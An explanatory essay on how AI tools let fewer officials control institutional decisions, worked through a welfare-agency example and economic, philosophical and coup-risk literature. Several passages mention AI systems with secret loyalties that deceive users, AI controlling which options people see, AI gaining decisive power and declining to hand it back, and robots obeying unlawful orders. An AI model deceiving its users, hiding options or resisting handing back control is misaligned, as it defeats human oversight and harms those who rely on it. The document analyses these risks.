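# How AI assistance can concentrate decision-making power, and why irreversible decisions and weak feedback make this riskier

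## What does it mean for AI assistance to concentrate decision-making power?

AI assistance concentrates decision-making power when it allows fewer people to decide what an institution does. Software takes over work that leaders once needed staff to do, from collecting information to carrying out decisions. This can happen without any change to the law or the organisation chart.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to cut a housing benefit for households whose income rose during the year. In the past, a policy team drafted such a rule, lawyers reviewed it, regional managers organised its introduction, and several hundred caseworkers applied it one file at a time. Now the agency's director and one operations official do all of this. A language model drafts the rule and checks it against the statute, and an automated system recalculates every payment overnight. These uses of AI are realistic. The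 Revolving Door Project, an American advocacy group critical of the Trump administration's AI policy, reports that US agencies use AI tools to sort public comments on proposed rules, and that AI is used in benefits programmes serving millions of people.

The statute in the example names the director as the person who makes the rule, exactly as before. So what has changed?

The agency, like an army or a central bank, is a high-impact institution, meaning that its decisions affect many people severely. The drafting and checking tools are decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The payment system also carries out the decision.

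### Formal and real authority

Part of the answer comes from Aghion and Tirole's 1997 economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can have the right to decide but lack control because she lacks information. When she knows little about a proposal, she usually does better to approve it than to pick an alternative blindly, so the subordinate who prepared it in effect makes the decision.

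Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects. The principal learns the facts with probability E and then picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. If she learns nothing, she depends on the agent, who learns the facts with probability e and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth only αB to her on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

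EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority, and they arise with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the director of the benefits agency fully understands one proposal in five, and her policy team fully understands nine in ten. The team then has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If AI tools let her understand four in five, the team's share drops to 18%, and she gains much more control without any new legal rights. The team's share probably drops further, because in the model an agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out, so the team would understand fewer than nine in ten proposals.

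AI can also shift real authority away from the director. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency make a superior more likely to rubber-stamp proposals. If she signs whatever the drafting tool produces, real authority passes to the operations official who set it up. The policy team loses real authority whether it moves to the director or to the official.

The director's right to reverse a bad rule later is only a partial remedy. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project after it has started but loses something by doing so. She steps in only when letting the project continue would hurt her more than stopping it, so she lets smaller mistakes stand.

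The lawyers, managers and caseworkers also had influence when they proposed nothing, because each could act as a check, a person or body able to stop, delay, expose or reverse a decision. A lawyer could refuse to certify the draft. A caseworker who kept meeting families that the rule had affected by mistake could hold back their files and call the regional office.

### Degree, scope and concentration

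Formal and real authority describe positions inside the agency. For the claimants outside it, what matters is the power somebody else has over their lives. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) measures this power along three dimensions. Degree is how substantial and robust the effects on a person are. Scope is how much of the person's life and how many of her choices they reach. Concentration is how many people the same actor has power over. Lazar also holds that when an organisation uses a decision-support tool to allocate welfare, the people using the tool exercise the power, so in the example all three measures apply to the two officials.

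The degree of the two officials' power goes up somewhat. The cut is no larger than before, but it is more robust because there is no longer a caseworker who might find an exception for a household. The scope of their power hardly changes as long as they run a single benefit. It would grow if they also took on disability payments and debt recovery, which is easy to imagine once the tools exist.

The concentration of power changes most. Suppose the agency has 400 caseworkers, each handling 250 of its 100,000 claimant households. The people who wrote the rule always reached all 100,000 households through its text, but 400 different caseworkers applied it. Now the people who wrote it also apply it to everybody. Lazar points out that when power is this concentrated, effects that are modest for each person can add up to a lot. For example, a cut of £20 a month from 100,000 households moves £24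 million a year.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) discusses a real example from American criminal justice, the COMPAS program, which courts use to predict reoffending and inform decisions on pretrial detention. Previously, an individual could only influence bail decisions across many US jurisdictions through legislatures or courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, can do so by telling the engineers to build in one understanding of fairness rather than another. Lazar offers this as an illustration and does not measure how many decisions such an instruction would change, so the example shows that this power exists but gives little evidence of how much anyone has used it.

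The same paper defines governing as settling an institution's norms, implementing them and enforcing them. In the old agency a different group of people did each of these jobs, but in the new one the same two people do all three.

### Counting who has to agree

Lazar's dimensions describe how much power the officials have over claimants, but not how many people must go along before the agency can act at all. In April 2026, RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published a model that offers a way to count them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The field's classic question is which procedures can turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking of the alternatives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*).

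The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. The smallest possible one has a single member, whom *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a formal study of how to combine the beliefs of several agents, calls a dictator. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition.

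We need some assumptions to apply this to the benefits rule. The outcome is that the rule is in force in most of the country, meaning at least six of ten regions. Each region has a manager and 40 caseworkers, and the rule is in force there if the manager introduces it and at least 21 caseworkers apply it. The head of policy must submit a draft, and one of three lawyers must certify it.

| Who has to go along | Before | After |
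|---|---|---|
| Director, who signs | 1 | 1 |
| Author of the draft | 1 (head of policy) | 1 (operations official) |
| Lawyers | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Regional managers | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| Caseworkers | 126 (21 in each of six regions) | 0 |
| Size of the minimal coalition | 135 | 2 |

The minimal coalition falls from 135 people to two. Before, roughly 3 × 10⁶⁹ different groups of 135 could have put the rule into force, so the director needed many of the lawyers, managers and caseworkers but could do without any particular one. Afterwards there is only one minimal coalition, and everybody knows who is in it.

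These figures depend heavily on what one counts as the decision. If the decision is only the wording of the rule, the old minimal coalition was the director, the head of policy and one lawyer, and the fall is from three to two. Managers and caseworkers should also drop out of the count if they would have carried out any instruction. The figure for "before" therefore lies somewhere between 3 and 135, depending on how much room the staff had to refuse or delay. The count should be based on real authority, because a purely legal count would miss the change. On paper, the minimal coalition was the director alone both before and after.

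Moon and Boudreaux built the model for a different purpose, to track the loss of human agency to AI. They describe three pathways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles, as happened to the caseworkers. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so join the decisive groups. This would happen in the agency if neither official could override the automated legal check; the minimal coalition would then have three members, including the software. The third pathway is agenda control, power over which options reach the person who decides. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), considers it the most subtle of the three because people do not know about the options an AI system has left out.

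Minimal size and distribution also apply to concentration among humans. When minimal size drops from 135 to two, fewer humans have to agree, whatever the software is doing. Distribution shows whether many different groups of people could settle the matter or only one. Composition needs adapting, because RAND uses it to track the mix of humans and AI systems, and the two officials' coalition is 100% human. Detecting concentration would require recording other things about the members, such as whether they work in the same office and whether one can dismiss the other, since a director who controls the official's career comes close to deciding alone.

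A person can also control the agenda, and counting how many people must agree will not reveal it. Suppose the operations official writes the instructions for the drafting tool, which returns three versions of the rule for the director to choose from. Both still have to agree, so the minimal coalition is still two. But if the official's instructions ruled out every version that exempts families with young children, he has rejected that exemption by himself, and the director may not know it was an option.

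The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The benefits agency has reached this condition for only one rule, and the officials would have to take over everything that other offices still settle before the description fitted. The coalition need not consist of machines, since two people who settled everything would also satisfy the definition. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be hard to leave: the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing systems from so many structures would be costly and complex. The last two reasons apply unchanged when humans are in charge, and the first applies too, except that the officials would have to agree instead of the AI systems.

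It is hard to measure who holds decision-making power in a working institution. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, among other trends. Aghion and Tirole considered the same kind of count for human subordinates, but cautioned that an agent who knows his boss will reject a project may never propose it, so few rejections can mean either that the agent is in charge or that the boss is. Similarly, an official who has tuned a drafting tool to his own taste will seldom override it, but this doesn't show that the tool runs the agency. Override rates are therefore useful mostly when we also know something about who configured the system.

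### Neighbouring subjects

Concentration of decisions inside institutions is different from concentration in the AI industry, and either can occur without the other. The industry is concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But even if forty suppliers competed, two officials would still be in charge of the housing benefit. An agency that bought everything from a monopolist could still keep its caseworkers. Market structure matters here when a supplier gains a say in the decision itself, as Northpointe's chief executive did.

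Stead and Hobbs focus mainly on an extreme outcome, in which a small group severely disempowers most people and nobody can contest or reverse the arrangement. The benefits agency is a much less extreme case, an ordinary institution in which a handful of people can do more than they used to. Most of the evidence from defence, finance and public administration concerns cases of roughly this scale.

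AI systems that take power for themselves are a different case, which Lazar distinguishes by whether people effectively control the system. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, its effects on others are an exercise of their power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale that they cannot control, the system itself may be exercising power. In the benefits agency, the officials can read the rule, change it and switch the payment system off, so the power is theirs. How often officials in that position do any of these things is a separate question.

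Having fewer people decide is not always bad. Two competent officials may write a better rule than a committee, and write it in time to be useful. The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the decision is irreversible and whether there is corrective feedback. An irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only through losses close to or greater than the original harm, as when a family loses its home because a payment stopped. Corrective feedback is information about a decision's results that reaches someone able and willing to change it, such as the caseworker's phone call to the regional office.

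## Why does AI make it easier to decide from the centre?

A caseworker who meets a family learns things about it that the director of the benefits agency does not know. For example, the extra income that triggered a cut to the family's housing benefit may have been a single payment towards a funeral. As long as only caseworkers know such facts, a director who wants good decisions has to leave some decisions to them. AI weakens this reason for delegating because it can bring local knowledge to the centre and help the people there work through much more of it.

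### Two limits on central control

The classic account of dispersed knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, but much of the argument applies to any large organisation. Experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place, but not what Hayek called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. He thought this knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may settle the decision. The planner therefore has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

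Hayek thought that the person on the spot also lacks some of the knowledge she needs, because she has to fit her decision to what is happening elsewhere. In a market she can go by prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and most users economise without knowing why. Caseworkers have no price to go by, so they rely on guidance, training and supervisors. For Hayek, the choice between central and local planning depended on whether it is easier to give one authority the knowledge dispersed among many people, or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. AI could make both easier, and much of the disagreement among economists is about which effect will be larger.

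Even if every fact reached the director, she could not take them all in. At five minutes a file, reading about 100,000 households would take her more than four years of full-time work. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) links this limit to Herbert Simon's 1955 concept of bounded rationality, the idea that limited attention restricts how much people can consider before they decide. A larger head office helps only partly, because organisations lose time and accuracy whenever knowledge passes from one person to another.

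### A model of headquarters and local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model both limits using the example of a café chain with a headquarters and N local managers, each running one café. The managers put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They compare central ownership, where headquarters owns all the cafés, with local ownership, where each manager owns hers and can carry on alone if negotiations with headquarters fail. This fallback gives her a stronger reason to make the effort.

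Three quantities determine which arrangement produces more. The coordination gain λ (at least 1) multiplies the value of effort when headquarters runs a café together with others. Local autonomy α (between 0 and 1) is the share of her effort's value that a manager can realise without headquarters. Processing capacity K is the number of cafés, out of N, that headquarters can take into account. Headquarters earns the coordination gain only on those K cafés.

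At first the model assumes that only the manager can hold her local knowledge, and that a café is worthless without it. Local ownership is then always better, however large λ is, which is Hayek's argument in formal terms. If headquarters owns ten cafés but works with only one manager, the other nine are useless to it, so there is nothing to coordinate.

Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own it along with the café, which makes the coordination gain available. When a manager and headquarters work with her café alone, a little more effort by her adds v, which we assume is the same for every manager. Under central ownership, that effort is worth λv in each of the K cafés that headquarters can process. Under local ownership, it is worth v in all N cafés, and every manager also has a fallback worth αv.

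The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. In half of those orders a manager joins before headquarters and has only what she can produce alone, so the fallback gets a weight of ½. The value of working with headquarters gets a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)). Adding up over all managers and dividing by v, central ownership gives them stronger incentives if

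Kλ(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) > N[(N − 1)/(2(N + 1)) + α/2]

which rearranges to

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that total surplus is higher under central ownership whenever this condition holds. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold, for example when headquarters' effort is especially valuable.

Take an organisation with ten units, and see how large λ has to be for different values of K and α:

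| Units headquarters can process | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| K = 5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| K = 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

When α is 0.5 and headquarters can follow only two of the ten cafés, coordination has to make effort about eight times as valuable before the condition guarantees that centralising is worthwhile. Few activities gain that much from coordination. If headquarters can follow all ten, with the same cafés and managers, a gain of a little over 60% is enough.

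### How AI moves knowledge and raises capacity

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI makes local knowledge transferable. It makes written knowledge easier to use, for instance by digitising old records. It extracts unwritten know-how from recordings and transcripts of experts at work. And it finds patterns that no person could list, as fraud detection systems do. In the benefits agency, a model trained on years of case notes could learn when experienced caseworkers tend to make an exception. The director could then apply something close to their judgement without asking them, and some of their real authority would pass to her.

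Brynjolfsson and Hitzig infer the rise in processing capacity (K) from technical advances and do not measure it inside an organisation. By 2025, language models could take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once, look up relevant facts in much larger collections, and answer faster and more cheaply than before. This is good evidence that a head office can read more, but weaker evidence that K has risen, because K also requires headquarters to understand how the units affect one another and to act on that in time.

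### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that headquarters and the managers cooperate to choose the arrangement with the larger economic surplus, the total value they produce together. In a public agency, the director may be able to centralise without anyone's agreement. She gains control, while claimants and regional staff suffer most of the harm if the decisions get worse, so she may centralise even where, in the model, the surplus is larger when the regions decide.

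Surplus also doesn't measure whether the director is entitled to this much control, or whether she will abuse it. A system that lets her match payments precisely to local need would also let her delay payments in regions that voted against the government. The 2021 paper *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* had already warned that when information moves to the centre, decision-making authority follows more easily, which could bring inequality, corruption or even totalitarianism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss political power outside their model, and think the danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether those who hold power are accountable. The model includes only the knowledge and effort of local staff, so it gives no value to their ability to refuse an instruction.

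A manager who has lost her fallback also has less reason to keep learning about her neighbourhood, and the model does not cover what happens as the knowledge headquarters has already collected gets older. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a related argument by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. People who learn about their own circumstances also add to the general knowledge everyone shares. If AI agents make this learning seem unnecessary, the shared stock may shrink and could even gradually disappear. This is a theoretical possibility that they have not observed, but Hayek's local knowledge looks especially exposed to it because it goes out of date so quickly. A director who relies on what caseworkers knew in 2026 may be badly informed by 2030, when few caseworkers may be left to update her.

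### Cheap answers and cheap questions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider what happens when headquarters learns what local people know. The economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies also covers the opposite case, in which local people can more easily learn things for themselves. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues set out and tested a simple version of this model in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (2013; journal version 2014).

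In the model, workers face a stream of problems, some more common than others. Learning to solve a problem is costly, so workers learn the common ones and take the rest to a manager. Each question uses up some of the manager's time, h. If workers can solve a fraction F of their problems alone, one manager can serve

s = 1/(h(1 − F))

workers. Suppose that caseworkers settle 80% of files themselves and that a question about a file takes a supervisor a quarter of the time that a caseworker spends on one. A supervisor can then look after 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20 caseworkers.

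Suppose the agency gives caseworkers a tool that explains the benefit rules in plain language. They can then settle 90% of files, so more decisions are made at their level and each supervisor can look after 40 of them. But if the agency instead makes it easier to ask the supervisor questions, say by halving h with software that sends over the file and a summary, there is less point in training caseworkers. They might then settle only 50% of files. More decisions would move up to the supervisor, who could look after 1/(0.125 × 0.5) = 16 people, fewer than at the start. If the caseworkers still settled 80%, the supervisor could look after 40. So in this model, better communication technology can either raise or lower the number of people under each manager.

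Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because he could not easily consult his government. As communication became easier, governments took over these decisions. Easier access to medical information had the opposite effect on nurses, who can now treat many complaints that once needed a doctor.

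The test used about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which gives people across a firm access to shared data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finances. Plant managers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, which make communication easier. The estimated effects are modest. A 60% increase in the use of planning software is associated with an increase in autonomy of 0.038 standard deviations, and the same increase in the use of intranets with a decrease of 0.040. Bloom and colleagues still consider the software's effect substantial, because a similar change in autonomy is associated with a 38% rise in the share of college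 graduates. To check whether the software was the cause, they used each firm's distance from the German town where SAP, the leading supplier, has its headquarters, since nearby firms were more likely to adopt the software. The effect on autonomy remained positive.

Making local knowledge available to headquarters is not enough to move decisions to the centre. Planning software put much of what a plant manager knew into a database that headquarters could read, yet plant managers with the software made more decisions themselves. It also matters who gets the tool and what they use it for. Modern AI, like computers in general, makes it easier both to get information and to communicate it, and Bloom and colleagues found that the number of computers per worker had no clear effect on autonomy. An agency may delegate more if it gives every caseworker an assistant for interpreting the rules, but it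 will probably delegate less if it uses the same model to summarise every file for the director.

### Evidence from firms

Some firms removed local discretion long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs Fields, an American cookie chain, built a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was now to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide which items each shop stocked and in what quantities. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use both cases to show that firms can centralise once headquarters can get local information. Both were relatively easy cases. Cookie sales, for example, are fairly predictable, and a bad batch shows up in the takings within a day.

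Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to rising concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. The equivalent measure across the private sector has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Research they review also finds that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger. But these figures describe how sales are divided among firms, and a very large chain can still let its shop managers choose the stock. Most of the growth also happened before firms had language models. Their review has one example of a language model running a business, Anthropic's Project Vend, in which the company's Claude model made the main decisions for a small shop in its office and the shop failed to make a profit.

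More direct evidence comes from a study of American manufacturing plants by the accounting researchers Labro, Lang and Omartian, summarised by the University of North Carolina's Kenan Institute. It examined predictive analytics, software that forecasts from past data. Plants that used more of this software became more efficient, and decisions moved towards headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict this shift, but Bloom and colleagues found the opposite for planning software. One possible explanation is that planning software mainly helps plant managers answer their own questions, while forecasts give headquarters targets to judge them against. However, Labro, Lang and Omartian's study shows only an association, and firms that already wanted tighter control may have been more likely to buy predictive analytics.

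Reports on more recent AI mostly concern management layers. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among companies that are cutting middle management, merging departments or using AI agents for routine work. It is less certain that AI is the reason. According to Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025), large technology firms had been cutting managers for several years, apparently to save money while spending on AI rose sharply. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that such flattening was still far from mainstream and that the largest changes were at companies that already had sophisticated digital systems.

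Two theoretical papers suggest how hierarchies may change as AI adoption spreads. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) shows that if AI reduces the number of levels but the organisation keeps the same capacity at the bottom, each superior has more direct subordinates. With 400 caseworkers, going from three levels to two raises the average from about seven to 20. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) predicts that the number of people under each manager will first fall and later rise. In most of the cases it models, early AI tools let less skilled people do entry-level work, and they bring more difficult problems to their superiors. A firm that has already dismissed those superiors will have a bottleneck when it most needs expert oversight.

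The number of management layers is a poor measure of where people make decisions. If the agency abolishes its regional managers, their decisions may go up to the director or down to caseworkers whom nobody has time to supervise. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask who can approve what without permission, as Bloom and colleagues did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list the effect of AI adoption on the centralisation of authority as a subject for future research.

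### What still keeps decisions local

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well disperse power. Much of the tacit knowledge in a franchise is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work is already written down in a manual. If AI makes the knowledge at headquarters transferable, a café owner can forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He expects access to spread widely, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

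In the model, giving local managers better tools would raise α. The table shows that once headquarters can process everything, raising α from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 lifts the threshold only from 1.6 to 2.2. But that limit comes from assuming that managers never do better alone than with headquarters. The model also rules out managers working together without headquarters, although networks of small independent businesses are part of what Goldfarb has in mind.

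His argument is stronger for markets than for high-impact institutions. A franchisee who has learned what headquarters knows can leave and open her own café, but a regional benefits manager with an excellent AI assistant cannot open her own benefits agency, because the statute gives the director the power to make the rule. Better tools will make the manager more useful, but she will make more of the decisions only if the director lets her.

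Some knowledge also remains hard to record. A caseworker may notice that a claimant is frightened of the partner who answers all the questions for her, but this will not be in the file unless the caseworker writes it down. Rare cases are also difficult, because systems that learn from past data have few examples of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect both obstacles to shrink as AI improves. For a welfare agency, though, rare cases matter out of proportion to their number, because a wrong decision may do the most harm to the households with the most unusual circumstances. Central control can raise average accuracy and still treat these households worse than a caseworker would have.

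Some decisions have to be made locally because a distant centre would respond too slowly. A signal takes between about 4 and 21 minutes to reach Mars, and a reply takes just as long, so a rover has to act on its own. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds. But letting machines decide locally doesn't necessarily spread power among more people. If one office writes the instructions for a thousand drones, it decides much of what they will do, even if each drone does its own computing.

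Laws can keep decision-making spread out even where centralising it would be cheaper. Privacy rules can stop an agency from pooling its data, and laws in finance, health and criminal justice may require a qualified person to make or review a decision. Better software might remove other barriers to centralising, but it does not remove these legal requirements. A government that finds them inconvenient can, however, try to change them.

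## Which checks disappear when AI does the work of subordinates?

A government usually needs other people's votes to change an inconvenient law. Staff are another check, because some of them might refuse to carry out an order. When the director of a benefits agency replaces her staff with software, she removes that check.

### How subordinates limit a leader

Suppose the director unlawfully orders the agency to hold back payments in regions that voted against the government. Under the old arrangement, she needs well over a hundred people to carry out the order. A lawyer can refuse to certify it. A regional manager can agree and then take three months to schedule the training. A caseworker can send the instruction to a newspaper, and the head of policy can resign and say why. Other caseworkers can decide doubtful files in the claimant's favour.

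If a subordinate refuses an order, the director loses one worker, whom she can often replace. A delay gives courts or voters time to intervene. It takes only one person to leak what she is doing to people outside the agency. Suppose each of the 414 people below her in the earlier count, from the head of policy to the caseworkers, has a one-in-200 chance of leaking the order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.995⁴¹⁴, or about 87%. If only the operations official is left, the chance is 0.5%.

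A well-documented refusal shows how these effects differ. On 20 October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, who had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

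The two refusals delayed the order by only a few hours, but the whole country learned from them that the government's most senior lawyers considered the order wrong. After a public outcry, the administration appointed a new special prosecutor within two weeks. He won a Supreme Court case for access to the recordings, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. If Nixon could have removed Cox without asking anybody, he would still have faced questions, but not from his attorney general.

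### Where discretion goes

Subordinates rarely refuse orders openly. Most of their influence comes from ordinary decisions about individual cases. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy. What a citizen gets from the state depends on these workers' judgements and on the routines they invent to cope with too many cases and too little time. Lipsky thought superiors could not simply abolish this discretion, because many situations are too complicated for a rulebook.

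*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described how computers had removed much of officials' discretion from two Dutch systems, student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official considers each file. In what the paper calls a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the file, but a computer sets the questions and largely determines the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or explain its results to the public. A motorist caught speeding by a camera could receive a fine that no official had considered.

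Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the discretion to interpret the law had moved from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Suppose the housing benefit statute doesn't say whether a one-off payment towards a funeral counts as income. Four hundred caseworkers would have given different answers, but whoever sets up the payment system decides once for all 100,000 households, perhaps without noticing that they are interpreting a law. Bovens and Zouridis saw this as a constitutional problem because system designers in effect make rules without facing the controls that apply to a legislature.

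Their examples were mass decisions that a programmer could reduce to fixed rules. A language model can also read a claimant's letter and apply a vague standard such as "undue hardship", so it can take over cases that would have stayed with a caseworker in 2002. It could bring back some of the exceptions that caseworkers used to make. But the operations official decides how generous the model should be, and the director can have him change this overnight for every household.

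This makes the director unusually dependent on the operations official. He is one of only two members of the minimal coalition, so he can block her unlawful order by himself, which no single caseworker could do. He is a weaker check if she can easily replace him, or learn to do his part herself with better tools.

### The argument about coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole states and argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, published the report in April 2025.

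Arguments that AI could remove checks on power start from the premise that rulers need cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. The premise has good historical support, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups, but the number of people who must actively help can be small. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded the remaining forces not to intervene. Those remaining forces still matter, since they could have stopped the coup.

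The next premise is that AI can do the work of the people whose cooperation the ruler needs. Davidson and colleagues are referring to future systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and public administration, and to robots that can fully replace soldiers. They say this requires capabilities far beyond those of 2025.

They calculate how large an AI workforce could be, starting from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 10⁸ of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 40% utilisation, this comes to 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems achieved as much per operation as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them. The calculation shows that there could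 be plenty of AI systems if they become good enough to replace soldiers and civil servants, but it gives no reason to believe that AI will reach the brain's efficiency by 2030.

Replacing people with AI wouldn't free a ruler from this limit if the AI also refused to help, so the argument assumes that AI can be loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because they expect pressure on developers to make government and military systems obey the law. But even leaders with no plans to seize power have an interest in obedient systems, and they already have the authority to ask for them. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions for when the two conflict, so they sometimes obey unlawful orders.

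If all of this is true, rulers no longer have to keep the loyalty of the people who carry out their orders, as rulers throughout history have had to. Strikes and civil disobedience also become less effective after a coup, because AI can do the strikers' work. The new ruler can even replace the supporters who helped him into office.

Davidson and colleagues describe what a ruler could do. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power this way, though they think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants much less power than that.

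Davidson and colleagues describe two other risk factors. One is that AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while really serving someone else. This would avoid the scrutiny that might prevent open loyalty to a leader. In 2025, training a model to deceive its users in this way took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover, but they expect it to become easier to do and harder to detect. The other is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Such a group could be dangerous even if the government and the army had automated nothing, because the people who would normally resist it would have far weaker tools.

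### Institutions that no longer need people

A ruler whose staff always obey may still want a healthy and educated population, because it produces the wealth he taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this incentive too. In its account, people influence economies and states both through deliberate acts, such as voting or going on strike, and because institutions depend on their work and thinking. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or represented.

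This can happen without a coup or anyone seeking power. Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't, so each has a reason to replace people even if all of them dislike the result. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that power will pass to AI systems. But it matters just as much that institutions no longer depend on people if a few officials remain in control, because they then need very little from everyone else.

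It is hard to test how much needing people makes institutions serve them. Kulveit and colleagues say the effect is difficult to recognise because we have never seen a society without it. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so there is no modern economy that runs mostly without workers to compare with. States that live off oil are perhaps the closest comparison, since they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil wealth goes with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Even oil states need soldiers and civil servants, though, so this evidence can't settle what would happen if a government needed neither.

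The forecast also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while institutions still need many people, those people keep much of their influence.

### A probability for the extreme outcome

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought's newsletter published this estimate in November 2026. It assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would therefore put the chance of reaching this outcome through such scenarios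 at about 12%.

The 23% is the author's own judgement, combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide. The model may make the author's beliefs more consistent, but it adds no evidence. The figure is therefore much more useful as a sign that someone who has thought about the problem in detail takes it seriously than as a measurement of the risk.

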